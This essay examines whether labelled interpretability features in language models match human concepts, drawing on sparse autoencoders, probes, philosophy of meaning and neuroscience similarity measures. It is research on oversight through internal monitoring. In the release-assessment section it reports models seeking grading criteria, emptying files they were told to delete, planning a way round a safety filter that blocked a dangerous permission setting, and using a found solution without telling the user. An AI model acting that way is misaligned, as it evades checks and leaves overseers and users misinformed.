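# Testing whether interpretable features correspond to human concepts

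## Features, labels and what an overseer assumes

Interpretability is the part of AI research that studies what happens inside a trained neural network between its input and its output. Training, rather than human design, produces these inner workings. It adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good enough, and the result is a program that its own developers cannot read. Interpretability researchers have built tools that split the network's internal activity into smaller components, called features, and they give each feature a short label in ordinary language, such as "deception" or "fear". An overseer, meaning any person or automated system that relies on labelled features to judge what a model is doing, can then watch the features while the model works. This helps only as far as the labels are accurate, and a real feature can have the wrong label.

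### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for the token, called the activation. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the list has 2,304 numbers, one per unit of the layer, so we can picture the activation as a point in a space with 2,304 axes.

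A direction in that space is a list of fixed weights, one for each unit. To find how far an activation lies along a direction, one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. With two units, an activation of (3, 1) and a direction of (0.6, 0.8) give 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. Much of interpretability relies on the hypothesis that human concepts correspond to such directions. A feature is a direction, or a unit of a tool that extracts directions, proposed as one meaningful component of the activation.

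It would be simpler to read the units one at a time, but many of them respond to things that have nothing to do with each other. In one small language model, a single unit responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers disagree about how common such units are. The usual explanation for them is superposition, the encoding of more features than there are units, so that features share units. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the hypothesis as a sum:

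x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

Here x is the activation, with n entries. Each f is the direction of one feature, and each a is that feature's strength in the current input. The number of features, m, is much larger than n, and almost all the strengths are zero for any given input.

For example, two units can represent three features as arrows from the centre of a circle, each 120 degrees from the next. When only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the activation measures 1 along the first arrow and −0.5 along each of the others, so a network that treats negative values as zero recovers the correct strengths. When the first two features are present together, both at strength 1, the activation measures only 0.5 along each of their arrows. Sharing units therefore causes little error as long as features seldom occur at the same time, which is why the hypothesis needs most of the strengths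 to be zero.

Superposition would explain why some units have several meanings, since a layer with more features than units must use some units for more than one feature. The post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* stresses that superposition and having units with several meanings are different things. A network with room for all its features could also have such units if it spread each feature over many units.

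### Two ways to obtain a feature

One way starts from the model, with no particular concept in mind. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train on a large collection of activations from the first. It has two halves. The encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list z, with one entry for each feature in its dictionary, and sets negative entries to zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from that list:

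x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + c

Each d is a direction that the SAE has learned, and c is a constant offset. Training adjusts both halves to make the following quantity small, on average over all the activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is λ times the total feature strength, so a feature stays active only where it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. Raising λ leaves fewer features active and makes the reconstruction worse. Some SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the K largest entries of z, setting the rest to zero.

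The dictionaries are large. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 features for the 2,304 units of Gemma-2-2B. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) set out to label the features of SAEs. Some of these SAEs had 131,000 features, and in all of them fewer than 60 were active at once.

The formula rewards an SAE for rebuilding activations from few pieces, but neither of its terms measures what those pieces mean. The method rests on the assumption that the pieces will match both the model's own features and human concepts. Korznikov and colleagues call this assumption fundamental.

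The other way starts from a chosen concept. Researchers collect one set of texts where the concept is present and another where it is absent, and record the model's activations on both. They can then train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts whether the concept is present from a weighted sum of the activation's entries. The list of weights is a direction. A cruder method, which needs no training, subtracts the average activation over the second set from the average over the first and uses the difference as the direction.

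The sets can be as small as one prompt each, as they are for some directions in the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), Anthropic's report on that model. For one of these directions, Anthropic took the activation at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario" and subtracted the activation at the end of "The following is a real scenario". Any other difference between the two sets also goes into the direction, and with only one pair of prompts, that difference can't be averaged out.

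For a concept known in advance, a classifier trained on the raw activations tends to work better than one trained on SAE features. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review a test by Kantamneni and colleagues on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. Classifiers trained on SAE features did not beat those trained on raw activations, even when examples were scarce or some of the answers were wrong. Peng and colleagues suggest that this is because the SAE reconstructs the activations imperfectly, so some of the information is lost before it reaches the classifier. They defend using SAEs to find concepts that nobody thought to look for. An overseer has a use for both methods, since a developer can train a classifier to detect deception but cannot train one for a problem it has not imagined.

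### How a feature gets its label

A probe has a label from the start because someone chose the concept before training it. An SAE feature starts with only an index number, and someone has to look at what activates it before giving it a label. Anthropic labelled feature 462980 in Claude Sonnet 4.5 "Fake or suspicious content" in this way.

Because there are so many features, a language model usually labels them. In the basic procedure, researchers run a large body of text through the model under study, pick out the passages on which a feature is most active, and prompt a second language model to describe what those passages have in common. That description becomes the label. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens of text. For each feature, they gave the labelling model, Llama 3.1 70B, 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, with the activating tokens marked and their activation strengths listed. One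 feature was active on phrases such as "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat", and its label described words for directional movement or change, often a return or reversal. Labelling a million features this way would cost about $200. Another model can then score each label by using it to predict which texts activate the feature.

The choice of excerpts affects the label. When Paulo and colleagues used only the examples that activated a feature most strongly, they tended to get specific labels that fit those examples but were wrong about much of the other text that activated it. Sampling evenly from weak to strong examples could instead produce labels so broad that they meant little. Some features had no simple description in terms of input. One made the model produce words related to reputation, but the texts that activated it showed no equally simple pattern.

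Excerpt length also matters, and Paulo and colleagues expect their procedure to do badly on features that depend on longer text. This seems to be a particular problem for concepts like deception, because whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker knew, and the evidence for that may appear thousands of tokens earlier. In a 32-token excerpt, a labelling model will mostly find words associated with lying.

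People sometimes replace automatic labels with their own. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic took most feature labels from an automated pipeline but wrote some by hand, including the labels for the four features it singled out as possible signs that the model recognised a test.

### Labelled features in a release assessment

Anthropic relied on labelled features again in April 2026, when it assessed Claude Mythos Preview. Its researchers trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. They listed concepts including deception, unsafe behaviour, distress and reward hacking (getting a high score on a task by illegitimate means), and used contrasting pairs of texts to find matching SAE features. They then sampled transcripts from the later stages of training, recorded each feature's highest value in each transcript, and flagged transcripts where that value was in the top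 one per cent relative to a reference set. A Claude model sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and discarded those in which the feature was active for an innocuous reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing a story with a deceitful character. People read the most worrying of the remaining groups.

In one flagged transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for the criteria for grading its work. In another, the model had to delete some files, but a bug left it without the tool to do so, and it emptied them instead. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active as it considered emptying them. Anthropic drew on cases like these, other readings of the activations, and steering experiments, which add a feature's direction to the activations to see how the output changes. It concluded that when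 the model oversteps, its active features often point to "some degree of awareness" that it is doing something dangerous or against the rules. The analyses used early versions of the model.

Anthropic sometimes checked feature labels against other evidence. In one session, a safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script, and the model planned to leave an opening through which the user could add the setting later. While it wrote out this plan, features related to evasion, secrecy and policy violation were active, although the text mentioned none of these things. These features could mean that the model thought it was doing wrong, or only that it was getting round a check. Anthropic settled on the narrower reading because another tool, which generates a written description of an activation, described the workaround as legitimate in the model's view.

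Later assessments have moved towards other tools. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, from June, combines probes with written descriptions of activations. Its executive summary states more flatly that when the model takes reckless or destructive actions, "it is aware that these actions are transgressive". Anthropic also warns that the descriptions can be invented and that on their own they show only an association between the model's situation and the concepts named. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, the written descriptions had become the main evidence about the model's internal states. These descriptions use sentences instead of labels, but an overseer still has to infer from the words what is happening in the model.

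### From the label to the model

When a feature labelled X is active, the overseer infers that the model is representing X. Depending on how much the overseer means by "representing", this assumes some or all of four things: that the feature reflects something the model learned, that the label fits, that the feature is related to other features as the concept is related to other concepts, and that the model's later computation uses the feature as information about the concept.

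Suppose an SAE produces a feature whose 40 strongest excerpts show a swindler charming a widow, a husband hiding an affair, a spy with a false passport and so on. The labelling model writes "deception", as most people would. Suppose also that nearly all the excerpts come from novels, and that the feature activates on fiction with a menacing tone. The feature is real, and it may well help the model predict the next word of a thriller. But it will be active when the model helps a user write a tense scene in which every character tells the truth, and inactive when the model cheerfully assures a customer that a refund has gone through when it has not. A filter like Anthropic's, which discards cases of fiction, would remove the first error but not the second, because nobody would have flagged that transcript.

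A case in the June assessment raises a similar doubt. A probe for "feeling bored" flagged a transcript in which a coding agent had found the finished solution to its task in the project's history and used it without telling the user. Anthropic calls this unexpected. The model may have represented something like boredom at that point, or the probe may also respond to something that boredom shares with cutting corners. We can't tell which from the probe's name.

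Neuroscientists faced this problem long before AI researchers did. They have had to judge whether two brains, such as two people's or a person's and a monkey's, represent the same things without being able to read either one directly. They cannot match the neurons of one human brain one-to-one with those of another, and electrodes and scanners give them numbers without labels. So they present the same stimuli, such as images or words, to both brains and compare the patterns of response. They have since applied the same methods to artificial networks. They have also found many cases where two systems seemed to agree for reasons that had little to do with what either represented.

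## What it takes for a feature to match a human concept

Before comparing a model with people, we must decide what counts as a match. The four things an overseer may assume about a labelled feature are separate claims. Some can be true of a feature while others are false, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the rest.

### Four claims about a feature

The *origin claim* is that the feature reflects something the model learned. It is false if the same text, architecture and extraction tool would have produced the feature without any training. Cases in which only this claim fails are contrived. For example, a network's early layers might keep their random starting weights while training adjusts the later ones. A random layer preserves much of what distinguishes its inputs, so some direction in it may separate Russian text from other text, with Bulgarian close by because the two languages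 largely share an alphabet. The later layers learn to use this direction to reply in Russian. The feature then fits its label, has the right neighbours and plays the right role in the model, but training did not produce it. This would hardly concern someone overseeing the model, but the origin claim still matters because people often accept a feature before anyone has shown that the model uses it, and a feature that comes only from the text or the tool is no evidence about the model.

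The *label claim* is that the feature is active when, and only when, the labelled concept applies, as people use that concept. Suppose a model has learned a "lying" feature that is close to its features for fraud and bluffing. When the feature is active, the later layers stop relying on what the speaker said, which is the right response to a lie. But the feature stays inactive on lies in legal prose, and it activates on honest witnesses who hesitate. This model has something like a concept of lying, but it is bad at detecting lies.

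The *relation claim* is that a feature is related to the model's other features as the concept is related to other human concepts. People consider guilt close to shame and far from arithmetic, so a guilt feature should be closer to features for shame than to features for arithmetic. A feature could be active in exactly the passages where someone feels guilty, and the model's later layers could use it to predict apologies and confessions, but its direction might still lie among features for court verdicts and be no closer to shame than to arithmetic. An overseer who searched near this feature for related emotions would find legal vocabulary.

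The *use claim* is that the model's later computation uses the feature as information about the concept. This claim can be false while the others are true if the feature is left over from earlier training. For example, an early stage of training might have rewarded the model for detecting lies, and a later stage might have made that skill useless. The feature would still be active whenever a speaker lies, and it would still be close to the feature for fraud, but no later layer would use it and the model's answers would be the same without it.

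### What makes an internal state about something

Philosophers have long asked what makes a state inside a brain or a machine about one thing rather than another, and their main answers correspond roughly to these claims. *Mapping representational mechanisms with deep neural networks* (Kieval, 2022) credits the most influential accounts to Jerry Fodor, Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan. The traditional approach, which is close to the label claim, is to show that a state has the right kind of causal connection with something in the world, so that its function is to track that thing.

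Tracking accounts have trouble explaining mistakes. Suppose the "deception" feature that responds to menacing thrillers is also active on lies. If the feature is about whatever activates it, then it is about deception-or-menace, and its response to the thrillers was not an error. But an overseer needs to be able to call it one. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem and disagree about how much progress anyone has made on it. *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, a post on a philosophy blog, recounts a conversation with three philosophers linked to Rutgers University, who held that nobody had ever properly solved it. The post's author thought tracking theories had still made important progress.

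Neuroscientists tend to use a less demanding notion of representation, as Kieval observes. They count encoded information as a representation if later processes can read it out to produce behaviour, which is close to the use claim. This allows for errors, since a feature that makes the model distrust a speaker can play the role of a lie detector even when it activates for someone who isn't lying. But a feature's role in later processing can be ambiguous too, because distrust is also the right response to a speaker who is honestly mistaken.

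The remaining answer is that internal states get their meaning from similarity of structure, in that they are related to one another as things in the world are. *Neurosemantics* (2002), a dissertation on the cerebral cortex, combines this with the system's history. On that account, the cortex builds models that share the structure of their surroundings, and what a model represents depends on the cortex's design principles and its past interaction with the environment. The philosopher Paul Churchland defended a version in which structure alone determines meaning.

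### Meaning as position in a space

Churchland's state-space semantics identifies a concept with a region of a network's activation space. The concept's meaning depends on that region's distances from the others. In *Neurophilosophy at Work* (2007), Churchland illustrates this with a network that learned to recognise faces. Activations for male and female faces fell into separate parts of the space, and similar faces had nearby activations. When a fifth of a photograph of a woman called Mary was covered, including her eyes, the network's middle layer filled in roughly the right eyes. Churchland concludes that a region in such a space carries knowledge about faces in general as well as Mary's.

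Churchland holds that a causal link to the world could not replace this structure, because such links depend on it. No law of nature connects socks, as socks, with a child's senses. The child has to combine many individually unreliable cues to tell socks from slippers, mittens and tea cosies, and this organised knowledge makes a reliable response to socks possible. On this view, a feature could satisfy the label claim only because something like the relation claim already held.

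In a 1992 book, Fodor and the philosopher Ernie Lepore objected to the idea that two concepts are similar if they occupy similar positions in the same space. Spaces are the same only if their dimensions have the same meaning, and deciding when two dimensions have the same meaning raises the original problem again. Their later paper, *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (Fodor and Lepore, 1999), gives an example with faces. If a dimension that stood for the width of the nose stands instead for the weight of the face's owner, distances in the new space no longer predict which faces look alike.

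A position in a space means nothing until something settles what the dimensions stand for. If they get their meaning from their position in another space, the same question arises about that space. If a dimension stands for redness because red things cause it to vary, Fodor and Lepore ask why the concept of a dog shouldn't get its meaning from dogs in the same way, without a space. Churchland's best reply is the argument about socks, but it shows only that a learner needs structure to track socks, not that the structure is what makes a state represent socks.

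Aarre Laakso, a philosopher, and Garrison Cottrell, a computer scientist, proposed ignoring the dimensions and comparing distances instead. In *How Can I Know What You Think?* (1998), they argue that points in two spaces represent the same thing if and only if they have the same distances to the other points around them. They present the same m stimuli to both networks, record the activations, compute the distance between every pair of activations within each network, and correlate the two lists of m(m − 1)/2 distances. The networks can have different numbers of units, and shifting, rotating, reflecting or uniformly stretching either space doesn't change the result. Neuroscientists later built representational similarity analysis (RSA) on the same idea, and Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013) titled their paper *Representational geometry* after the arrangement that such distances describe.

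Laakso and Cottrell tried this on small networks that learned to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They encoded the colours as numbers in four ways, which they compared to the sense organs of different species. Three of the codes were measurements of the light. The fourth was only each sample's position in the list, which carried some information because the list was ordered by colour. The middle layers of networks with the same code had correlations above 0.87, and those of networks with different light-based codes had correlations above 0.8. In a second experiment, networks that shared a code but had from 3 to 10 middle units correlated at 0.93 on average. Laakso and Cottrell concluded that they had a robust criterion of similar content.

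The evidence is weaker for networks whose inputs really differed. Two of the light-based codes were almost perfectly correlated before any training, and the third correlated with both at about 0.6. The list-number code had almost nothing in common with the others, and in the second experiment the networks that used it correlated at only about 0.3 with those that used light measurements, although both groups had learned the same five categories. Laakso and Cottrell thought the likely reason was shorter training. Whatever the reason, networks can learn the same labels and arrange the items differently. Townsend (2023) extended the method to face-recognition networks and found that the relations between categories of face could vary between networks and might reflect "artificial relations rather than intuitive concepts".

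Fodor and Lepore answered that the method addresses the wrong question. The axes of an activation space are neurons or units, while the axes of a space of meanings would be properties such as hardness or colour. A measure that finds similar arrangements in two brains with different numbers of neurons shows that the brains are in similar states. Showing that those states have similar meanings takes a further argument, which Fodor and Lepore say Churchland never supplied. *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis* illustrates the problem with two people thinking of a dog. One thinks of it as low in size and medium in speed, the other as low in usefulness and medium in furriness. The dog has the same position in both spaces, but the two people represent it differently.

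### A scale that reads the same in both directions

Churchland conceded that Laakso and Cottrell had relied on the outside world to match points in one network with points in another, pairing points that the same colour had caused. The philosopher Evan Tiffany complained that this was a causal theory of meaning in disguise. Churchland replied that the shape of the arrangement is enough to pair the points, even without knowing what caused them, but whether that works depends on the shape.

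Suppose a customer asks whether a refund has gone through, and the agent knows that nobody has started it. People rate four possible replies and place them at equal steps from honest to deceptive:

| Reply | Position | Position with the ends swapped |
|---|---|---|
| A: "No, nobody has started it." | 0 | 3 |
| B: "It may take a little while." | 1 | 2 |
| C: "We're processing it now." | 2 | 1 |
| D: "It's already in your account." | 3 | 0 |

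In either column, neighboring replies are 1 apart, A and C are 2 apart, B and D are 2 apart, and A and D are 3 apart. Swapping the ends replaces each position x with 3 − x, which leaves every distance unchanged. Suppose a model's activations for the four replies also lie at equal steps along a line, and we have the distances but no record of which reply produced which point. The honest end of the human scale can be matched perfectly to either end of the line, so we can't tell from the distances alone which end is deception. Churchland calls this "translational indeterminacy".

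Uneven spacing removes the problem. Suppose people place four replies at 0, 1, 3 and 6 on a scale from honest to deceptive, and the model's points have the same gaps. All six distances agree under the correct matching. If the ends are swapped, the distance of 1 between the two most honest replies is matched with a distance of 3, so the crowded end of the model's line must be the honest one. Churchland's procedure does the same with solid shapes in any number of dimensions. It lays the longest edge of one shape along the longest edge of the other, then rotates until the corners coincide. If the shape is irregular, only one orientation gives a perfect fit. Churchland thinks perfectly symmetrical arrangements are extremely unlikely in trained networks, which seems right for a network with hundreds of concepts.

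An overseer may have far fewer items and noisy measurements. Churchland scores a match by taking each pair of corresponding distances, dividing their difference by their sum, averaging the results and subtracting the average from 1. For the uneven set, the correct matching scores 1 and the swapped matching scores 0.75. Laakso and Cottrell's correlation gives the swapped matching 0.54, so someone who tried only that matching could easily take it for a fairly good one.

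Even a perfect and unique match doesn't establish what the scale measures. Prices of £0, £1, £3 and £6 have the same six pairwise distances as the four replies, and four remarks of increasing rudeness could too. If we already assume that the line represents deception, the shape shows which point corresponds to which reply, but it is weak evidence for that assumption. Larger sets of items make a coincidence less likely, but they don't help when another property varies along with the one of interest. Grujičić (2024) makes this point about vision in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*. People rely on shape and many networks rely on texture, but the two can have similar geometries because objects with similar shapes often have similar textures.

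The distances also leave the sign of the feature open, because they are the same whether its activation rises or falls with deception. Churchland explicitly counts such mirror images as equivalent. But an alarm set to go off at high values would flag honest replies if the sign were reversed. We can settle the sign by checking the activation on one reply whose honesty we already know. That check uses the link between the feature and its cause, which Churchland wanted to do without. An overseer has no reason to do without it, and can sensibly treat structure and covariation as evidence about different claims.

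### Which human concept

A comparison also needs a fixed human concept, but people's concepts vary. Ten people asked whether a seller who keeps quiet about a known fault has deceived the buyer may well disagree. People also connect their concepts differently. Fodor and Lepore imagine two people whose ideas of Nebraska are alike except that one thinks it is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara and the other has never heard of Guadalajara. They imagine two others who agree that being well read matters in judging both philosophers and engineers, but disagree about which it matters more for. They ask what principle would measure how different these people's concepts are, and find none. Churchland accepts that everyone's concepts differ a little, and calls it "a minor marvel that anyone ever understands anyone else".

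A label contains much less than any of these concepts. People know that deceivers usually know the truth, that deception damages trust, and that magicians and poker players deceive with everyone's consent, but the label "deception" includes none of this. A feature for outright lies and a feature for misleading omissions could both get this label, even though each would fail to activate on most of the other's examples. Words also have several senses. For example, "afraid" doesn't express fear in "I'm afraid we've sold out."

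We could require only that a feature's concept be similar to the human one, but Fodor and Lepore argue that similarity is too weak to support the explanations we want from meaning. A zircon is similar to a diamond, but someone who wants a diamond may not want a zircon. It can matter in what respect two things are similar. For example, telling people what they want to hear is similar to deceiving them, and the two overlap, but a developer would respond differently to a model that flatters its users than to one that misleads them about its work.

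Averaging people's judgements is risky as well. If half of a group counts the silent seller as a deceiver and half doesn't, the average is a half-deceptive seller, which may be nobody's opinion. It is safer to keep the individual judgements. Suppose 20 people judge 100 statements, and on 70 of the statements at least 18 people give the same answer. The feature can be marked right or wrong on those 70, but on the other 30 we can test only whether it differs from individual people's judgements more than those judgements differ from each other.

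For oversight, a written definition may be even better. A developer could define deception as saying something the speaker has good evidence against in order to make someone believe it, and then test the feature on cases that the definition covers. This makes the label testable, but it replaces the concept in general use with one chosen for a purpose. That should be acceptable as long as people who later read the label also read the definition.

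### Features that match no human concept

Some features may be useful to a model without matching any concept people have. Peng and colleagues define an interpretable feature as one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept, and they specify concepts by descriptions in ordinary language. They also argue for using SAEs to find unknown concepts, but by "unknown" they mean that the researcher could not name the right concept in advance. The concept may still be a familiar one, as when someone discovers that surprise predicts how many people click on a headline.

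People can also use a concept that they have no word for. For example, Peng and colleagues list a feature for something that ends in "it". Nobody needs a word for this, but anyone can apply the description after reading it once. The worrying features are those that people could not learn to predict from any description of reasonable length.

The main reason to expect features that match no human concept is that training rewards a language model for using any regularity that helps it predict text, whether or not a person has ever noticed it. A model can combine thousands of weak cues, more than any reader could keep in mind. Churchland's account of learning also supports this expectation. On his account, the regions that a network forms depend on the statistics of its inputs and the demands of its task, and a language model's inputs are tokens, trillions of which it has to predict, as no person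 has had to do. The reliance of vision networks on texture also shows that a system can do a human task well by using properties that people mostly don't use for it.

Language models, however, learn mostly from text that people wrote using human concepts. When it matters to a story whether a character is lying, the text that follows depends on what people count as a lie, even in borderline cases, so a model that classified lies differently would predict it less accurately. Vision networks trained on photographs are under much less pressure to learn human concepts, so their use of texture is a poor guide to language models. The structure of the world may also lead different learners to the same categories. Laakso and Cottrell's networks grouped colours much as people do, despite differing in size and input, but this is weaker support than it looks because the researchers had taught them the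 human colour categories.

These arguments probably apply to different features. Human-like features seem likely for subjects that people write about constantly, such as lying in stories, and less likely for details the model tracks only to make predictions or for mixtures of weak cues. The case for human-like features is also weaker when later training rewards a model for completing tasks, because success doesn't have to depend on how people would describe what the model did.

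The usual labelling procedure would not directly reveal a feature of this kind. A labelling model answers in human words and will nearly always find some that fit its excerpts, so the feature would go into the dictionary under the nearest human phrase. A poor score for the label would be a warning, but a badly written label for an ordinary concept would also score poorly.

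## How neuroscience compares two representations

When a person and a language model read the same sentence, a brain scanner produces one list of numbers and a layer of the model produces another. The usual scanning method, fMRI, tracks blood oxygen and gives one number for each voxel, a small cube of brain tissue containing many thousands of neurons. A study may use a few hundred voxels, while a layer of a language model may have thousands of units, and no voxel corresponds to a particular unit. The units of two networks that started training from different random weights don't correspond one-to-one either.

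Neuroscientists compare systems for several reasons. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) mentions testing whether a brain region in monkeys uses the same code as its human counterpart, and testing which artificial network best models recordings from a brain.

Both systems receive the same M stimuli, so the data form two tables, X and Y. Each table has M rows, one per stimulus, and a column for each unit of its system. The rows correspond across the tables but the columns don't, so the measures in use compare the tables without knowing which columns belong together. They do this in different ways, and each ignores some differences between the tables.

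### Representational similarity analysis

RSA compares distances between rows, as Laakso and Cottrell did. Take a toy network with two units. The first has the value 2 when a speaker is lying and 0 otherwise, and the second has the value 2 when the speaker is frightened and 0 otherwise. A calm lie produces the activation (2, 0), a true statement from a frightened speaker produces (0, 2), and a frightened lie produces (2, 2). The squared distance between the first two is (2 − 0)² + (0 − 2)² = 8. Doing this for every pair gives the dissimilarity matrix:

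| | Calm lie | Frightened truth | Frightened lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm lie | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Frightened truth | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Frightened lie | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The researcher then correlates this matrix with the second system's, counting each pair of stimuli once. Many researchers use a rank correlation, which measures only whether pairs that are farther apart in one system also tend to be farther apart in the other.

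The correlation between two dissimilarity matrices must exclude the zeros on their diagonals. Every dissimilarity matrix has these zeros in the same places, and nearly all its other entries are larger, so including the zeros makes unrelated matrices appear similar. *Avoiding illusory effects in representational similarity analysis* (2017) demonstrates this with simulated data sets that had nothing in common but still produced convincing correlations.

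Because of noise, two sentences with identical true responses will give slightly different measurements, so their measured distance will be above zero. Cross-validation can correct this bias. The researcher subtracts one sentence's response from the other's in one scanning run, does the same in a second run, multiplies the two lists of differences entry by entry and adds the results. Chance differences in one run are unrelated to those in the other, so their products cancel on average. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt and colleagues, 2023) explains that when the true distance is zero, these estimates fall evenly above and below zero.

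Cross-validation also helps when researchers fit a network to the brain before comparing the two, for example by giving some of the network's units more weight. The fitted network can match quirks of the people and stimuli in the study. Schütt and colleagues therefore fit the weights on some of the people and stimuli, then score the result on distances among the remaining stimuli in the remaining people. A distance needs two stimuli, so researchers can't hold out just one at a time. The method needs at least six stimuli, in two groups of three.

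Because of noise, even a perfect model would not reach a correlation of 1, so researchers estimate a noise ceiling, the highest score such a model could be expected to get. For RSA, they commonly make a rather cautious estimate by correlating each person's matrix with the average matrix of everyone else. If those correlations average 0.4, a network that scores 0.35 agrees with the people almost as well as they agree with one another. A network at the ceiling may still differ from the brain in ways that the data are too noisy to reveal.

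Two representations can also correlate highly but differ in shape. In *The topology of representational geometry*, Brown and Farivar (2025) sampled 1,000 points from the surface of a hollow doughnut and flattened them onto a ring. A doughnut has two separate loops, one around the hole and one around the tube, while a ring has only the first. The dissimilarity matrices for the two shapes still had a rank correlation of 0.986. This difference matters in neuroscience because the responses of certain cells that rats use for navigation are arranged like a doughnut, while those of cells that respond to the orientation of edges form a single loop.

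### Other measures of agreement

Researchers commonly use four more measures. Before computing any of them, they subtract each column's mean so that every unit averages zero over the stimuli.

*Linear centered kernel alignment* (CKA) uses inner products between rows instead of distances. Multiplying two stimuli's activations entry by entry and adding the results gives their inner product, which is large when the same units respond strongly to both. Let K be the M × M table of inner products for X, and L the table for Y. Then

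CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

where each sum runs over all pairs of stimuli, including each stimulus with itself. The result lies between 0 and 1.

*Procrustes distance* rotates one set of points until it lies as close as possible to the other. After scaling both tables so that their squared entries add up to 1, it is

d = min ‖X − YQ‖

where Q can be any rotation or reflection, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. If one system has fewer units, columns of zeros make up the difference. The distance is 0 for a perfect fit.

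*Canonical correlation* looks for a weighted sum of X's units and a weighted sum of Y's units that rise and fall together:

ρ₁ = max corr(Xa, Yb)

Here a and b are the two lists of weights. The procedure then repeatedly finds the next best pair of sums uncorrelated with those already found. The usual summary is the average of these correlations.

*Linear regression* predicts each of Y's units from a weighted sum of X's units. It chooses a table of weights W that makes

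‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖²

as small as possible, where the second term discourages large weights. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual responses to stimuli left out of the fitting, averaged over Y's units. Regression has a direction, since a brain region may be predictable from a network that is not predictable from it.

The measures differ in which changes to a representation they ignore:

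| Measure | Shift or uniform scaling | Rotation or reflection | Stretching some directions more than others |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA with Euclidean distances | Ignores | Ignores | Responds |
| Linear CKA | Ignores | Ignores | Responds |
| Procrustes distance | Ignores | Ignores | Responds |
| Canonical correlation | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores |
| Regression from X (changes to X) | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores, apart from the effect of λ |

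All of them also ignore the order of the units. Rotating Y can change a regression score, because the score is an average over Y's units. RSA has many variants, and the table covers only the one that uses ordinary distances.

The last column can make a large difference. Adding a calm truth, with activation (0, 0), to the three sentences above gives four sentences on which to compare the toy network with a copy whose first unit has values three times as large. The two networks' squared distances between sentences correlate at only 0.59. Linear CKA is 0.78, and the Procrustes distance is 0.46, where the maximum is about 1.41. But the canonical correlations are all 1, and regression without a penalty predicts the copy perfectly. In the original network, the calm lie is equally far from the frightened lie and the calm truth. In the copy, its squared distance from the calm truth is nine times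 its squared distance from the frightened lie. Whether the two networks "have the same representation" depends on whether that change matters for the question at hand.

### What the distances leave out

Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte (2017), in *Representational models*, showed that several of neuroscience's methods use the same information. They examined RSA, encoding analysis (regression from properties of the stimuli to brain responses) and pattern component modelling, which fits a probability distribution to the responses. All three depend on the data only through the second moment:

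G = XXᵀ / N

The second moment is the table of inner products between stimuli, without centring, divided by the number of units N. The distances follow from it. In the toy network, the calm lie and the frightened truth each have an inner product of 4 with themselves and 0 with each other, so their squared distance is 4 + 4 − 2 × 0 = 8, as before. If the noise is normally distributed, the second moment also determines how well anyone could read any property of the stimuli from the whole population of neurons.

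The second moment contains no information about which neuron does what, where the neurons are, or whether a property is carried by a few neurons or shared by thousands. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte consider this a useful simplification, since the neurons that receive a region's output can combine signals from many cells. They accept that it may be a disadvantage for other questions, and it is a disadvantage for an overseer, who wants to know whether a particular feature carries a particular concept.

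Rotating the toy network's activations by 45 degrees shows what goes missing:

| Sentence | Original units | Units after rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Calm lie | (2, 0) | (1.41, 1.41) |
| Frightened truth | (0, 2) | (−1.41, 1.41) |
| Frightened lie | (2, 2) | (0, 2.83) |
| Calm truth | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The squared distances among the first three sentences are still 8, 4 and 4, and those involving the calm truth are also unchanged, so RSA and linear CKA give a perfect score of 1. In the original network, though, the first unit detected lies, with a value of 2 for both lies and 0 for both truths. After the rotation, its value is 0 for both the frightened lie and the calm truth, so no threshold on it separates lies from truths. No threshold on the second unit does either, because it has the same value for the calm lie and the frightened truth.

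We can measure the loss with two definitions from *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026). A response's sensitivity to a property is the share of the uncertainty about the property that the response removes. If the four sentences are equally likely, there is one bit of uncertainty about whether the speaker is lying. The original first unit removes all of it, so its sensitivity is 1. After the rotation, the unit shows whether the speaker is lying for two sentences and leaves an even chance for the other two, so its sensitivity is 0.5. The unit's specificity to lying is the share of its own variation that lying accounts for. This falls from 1 to a third because fear now also changes the unit's value.

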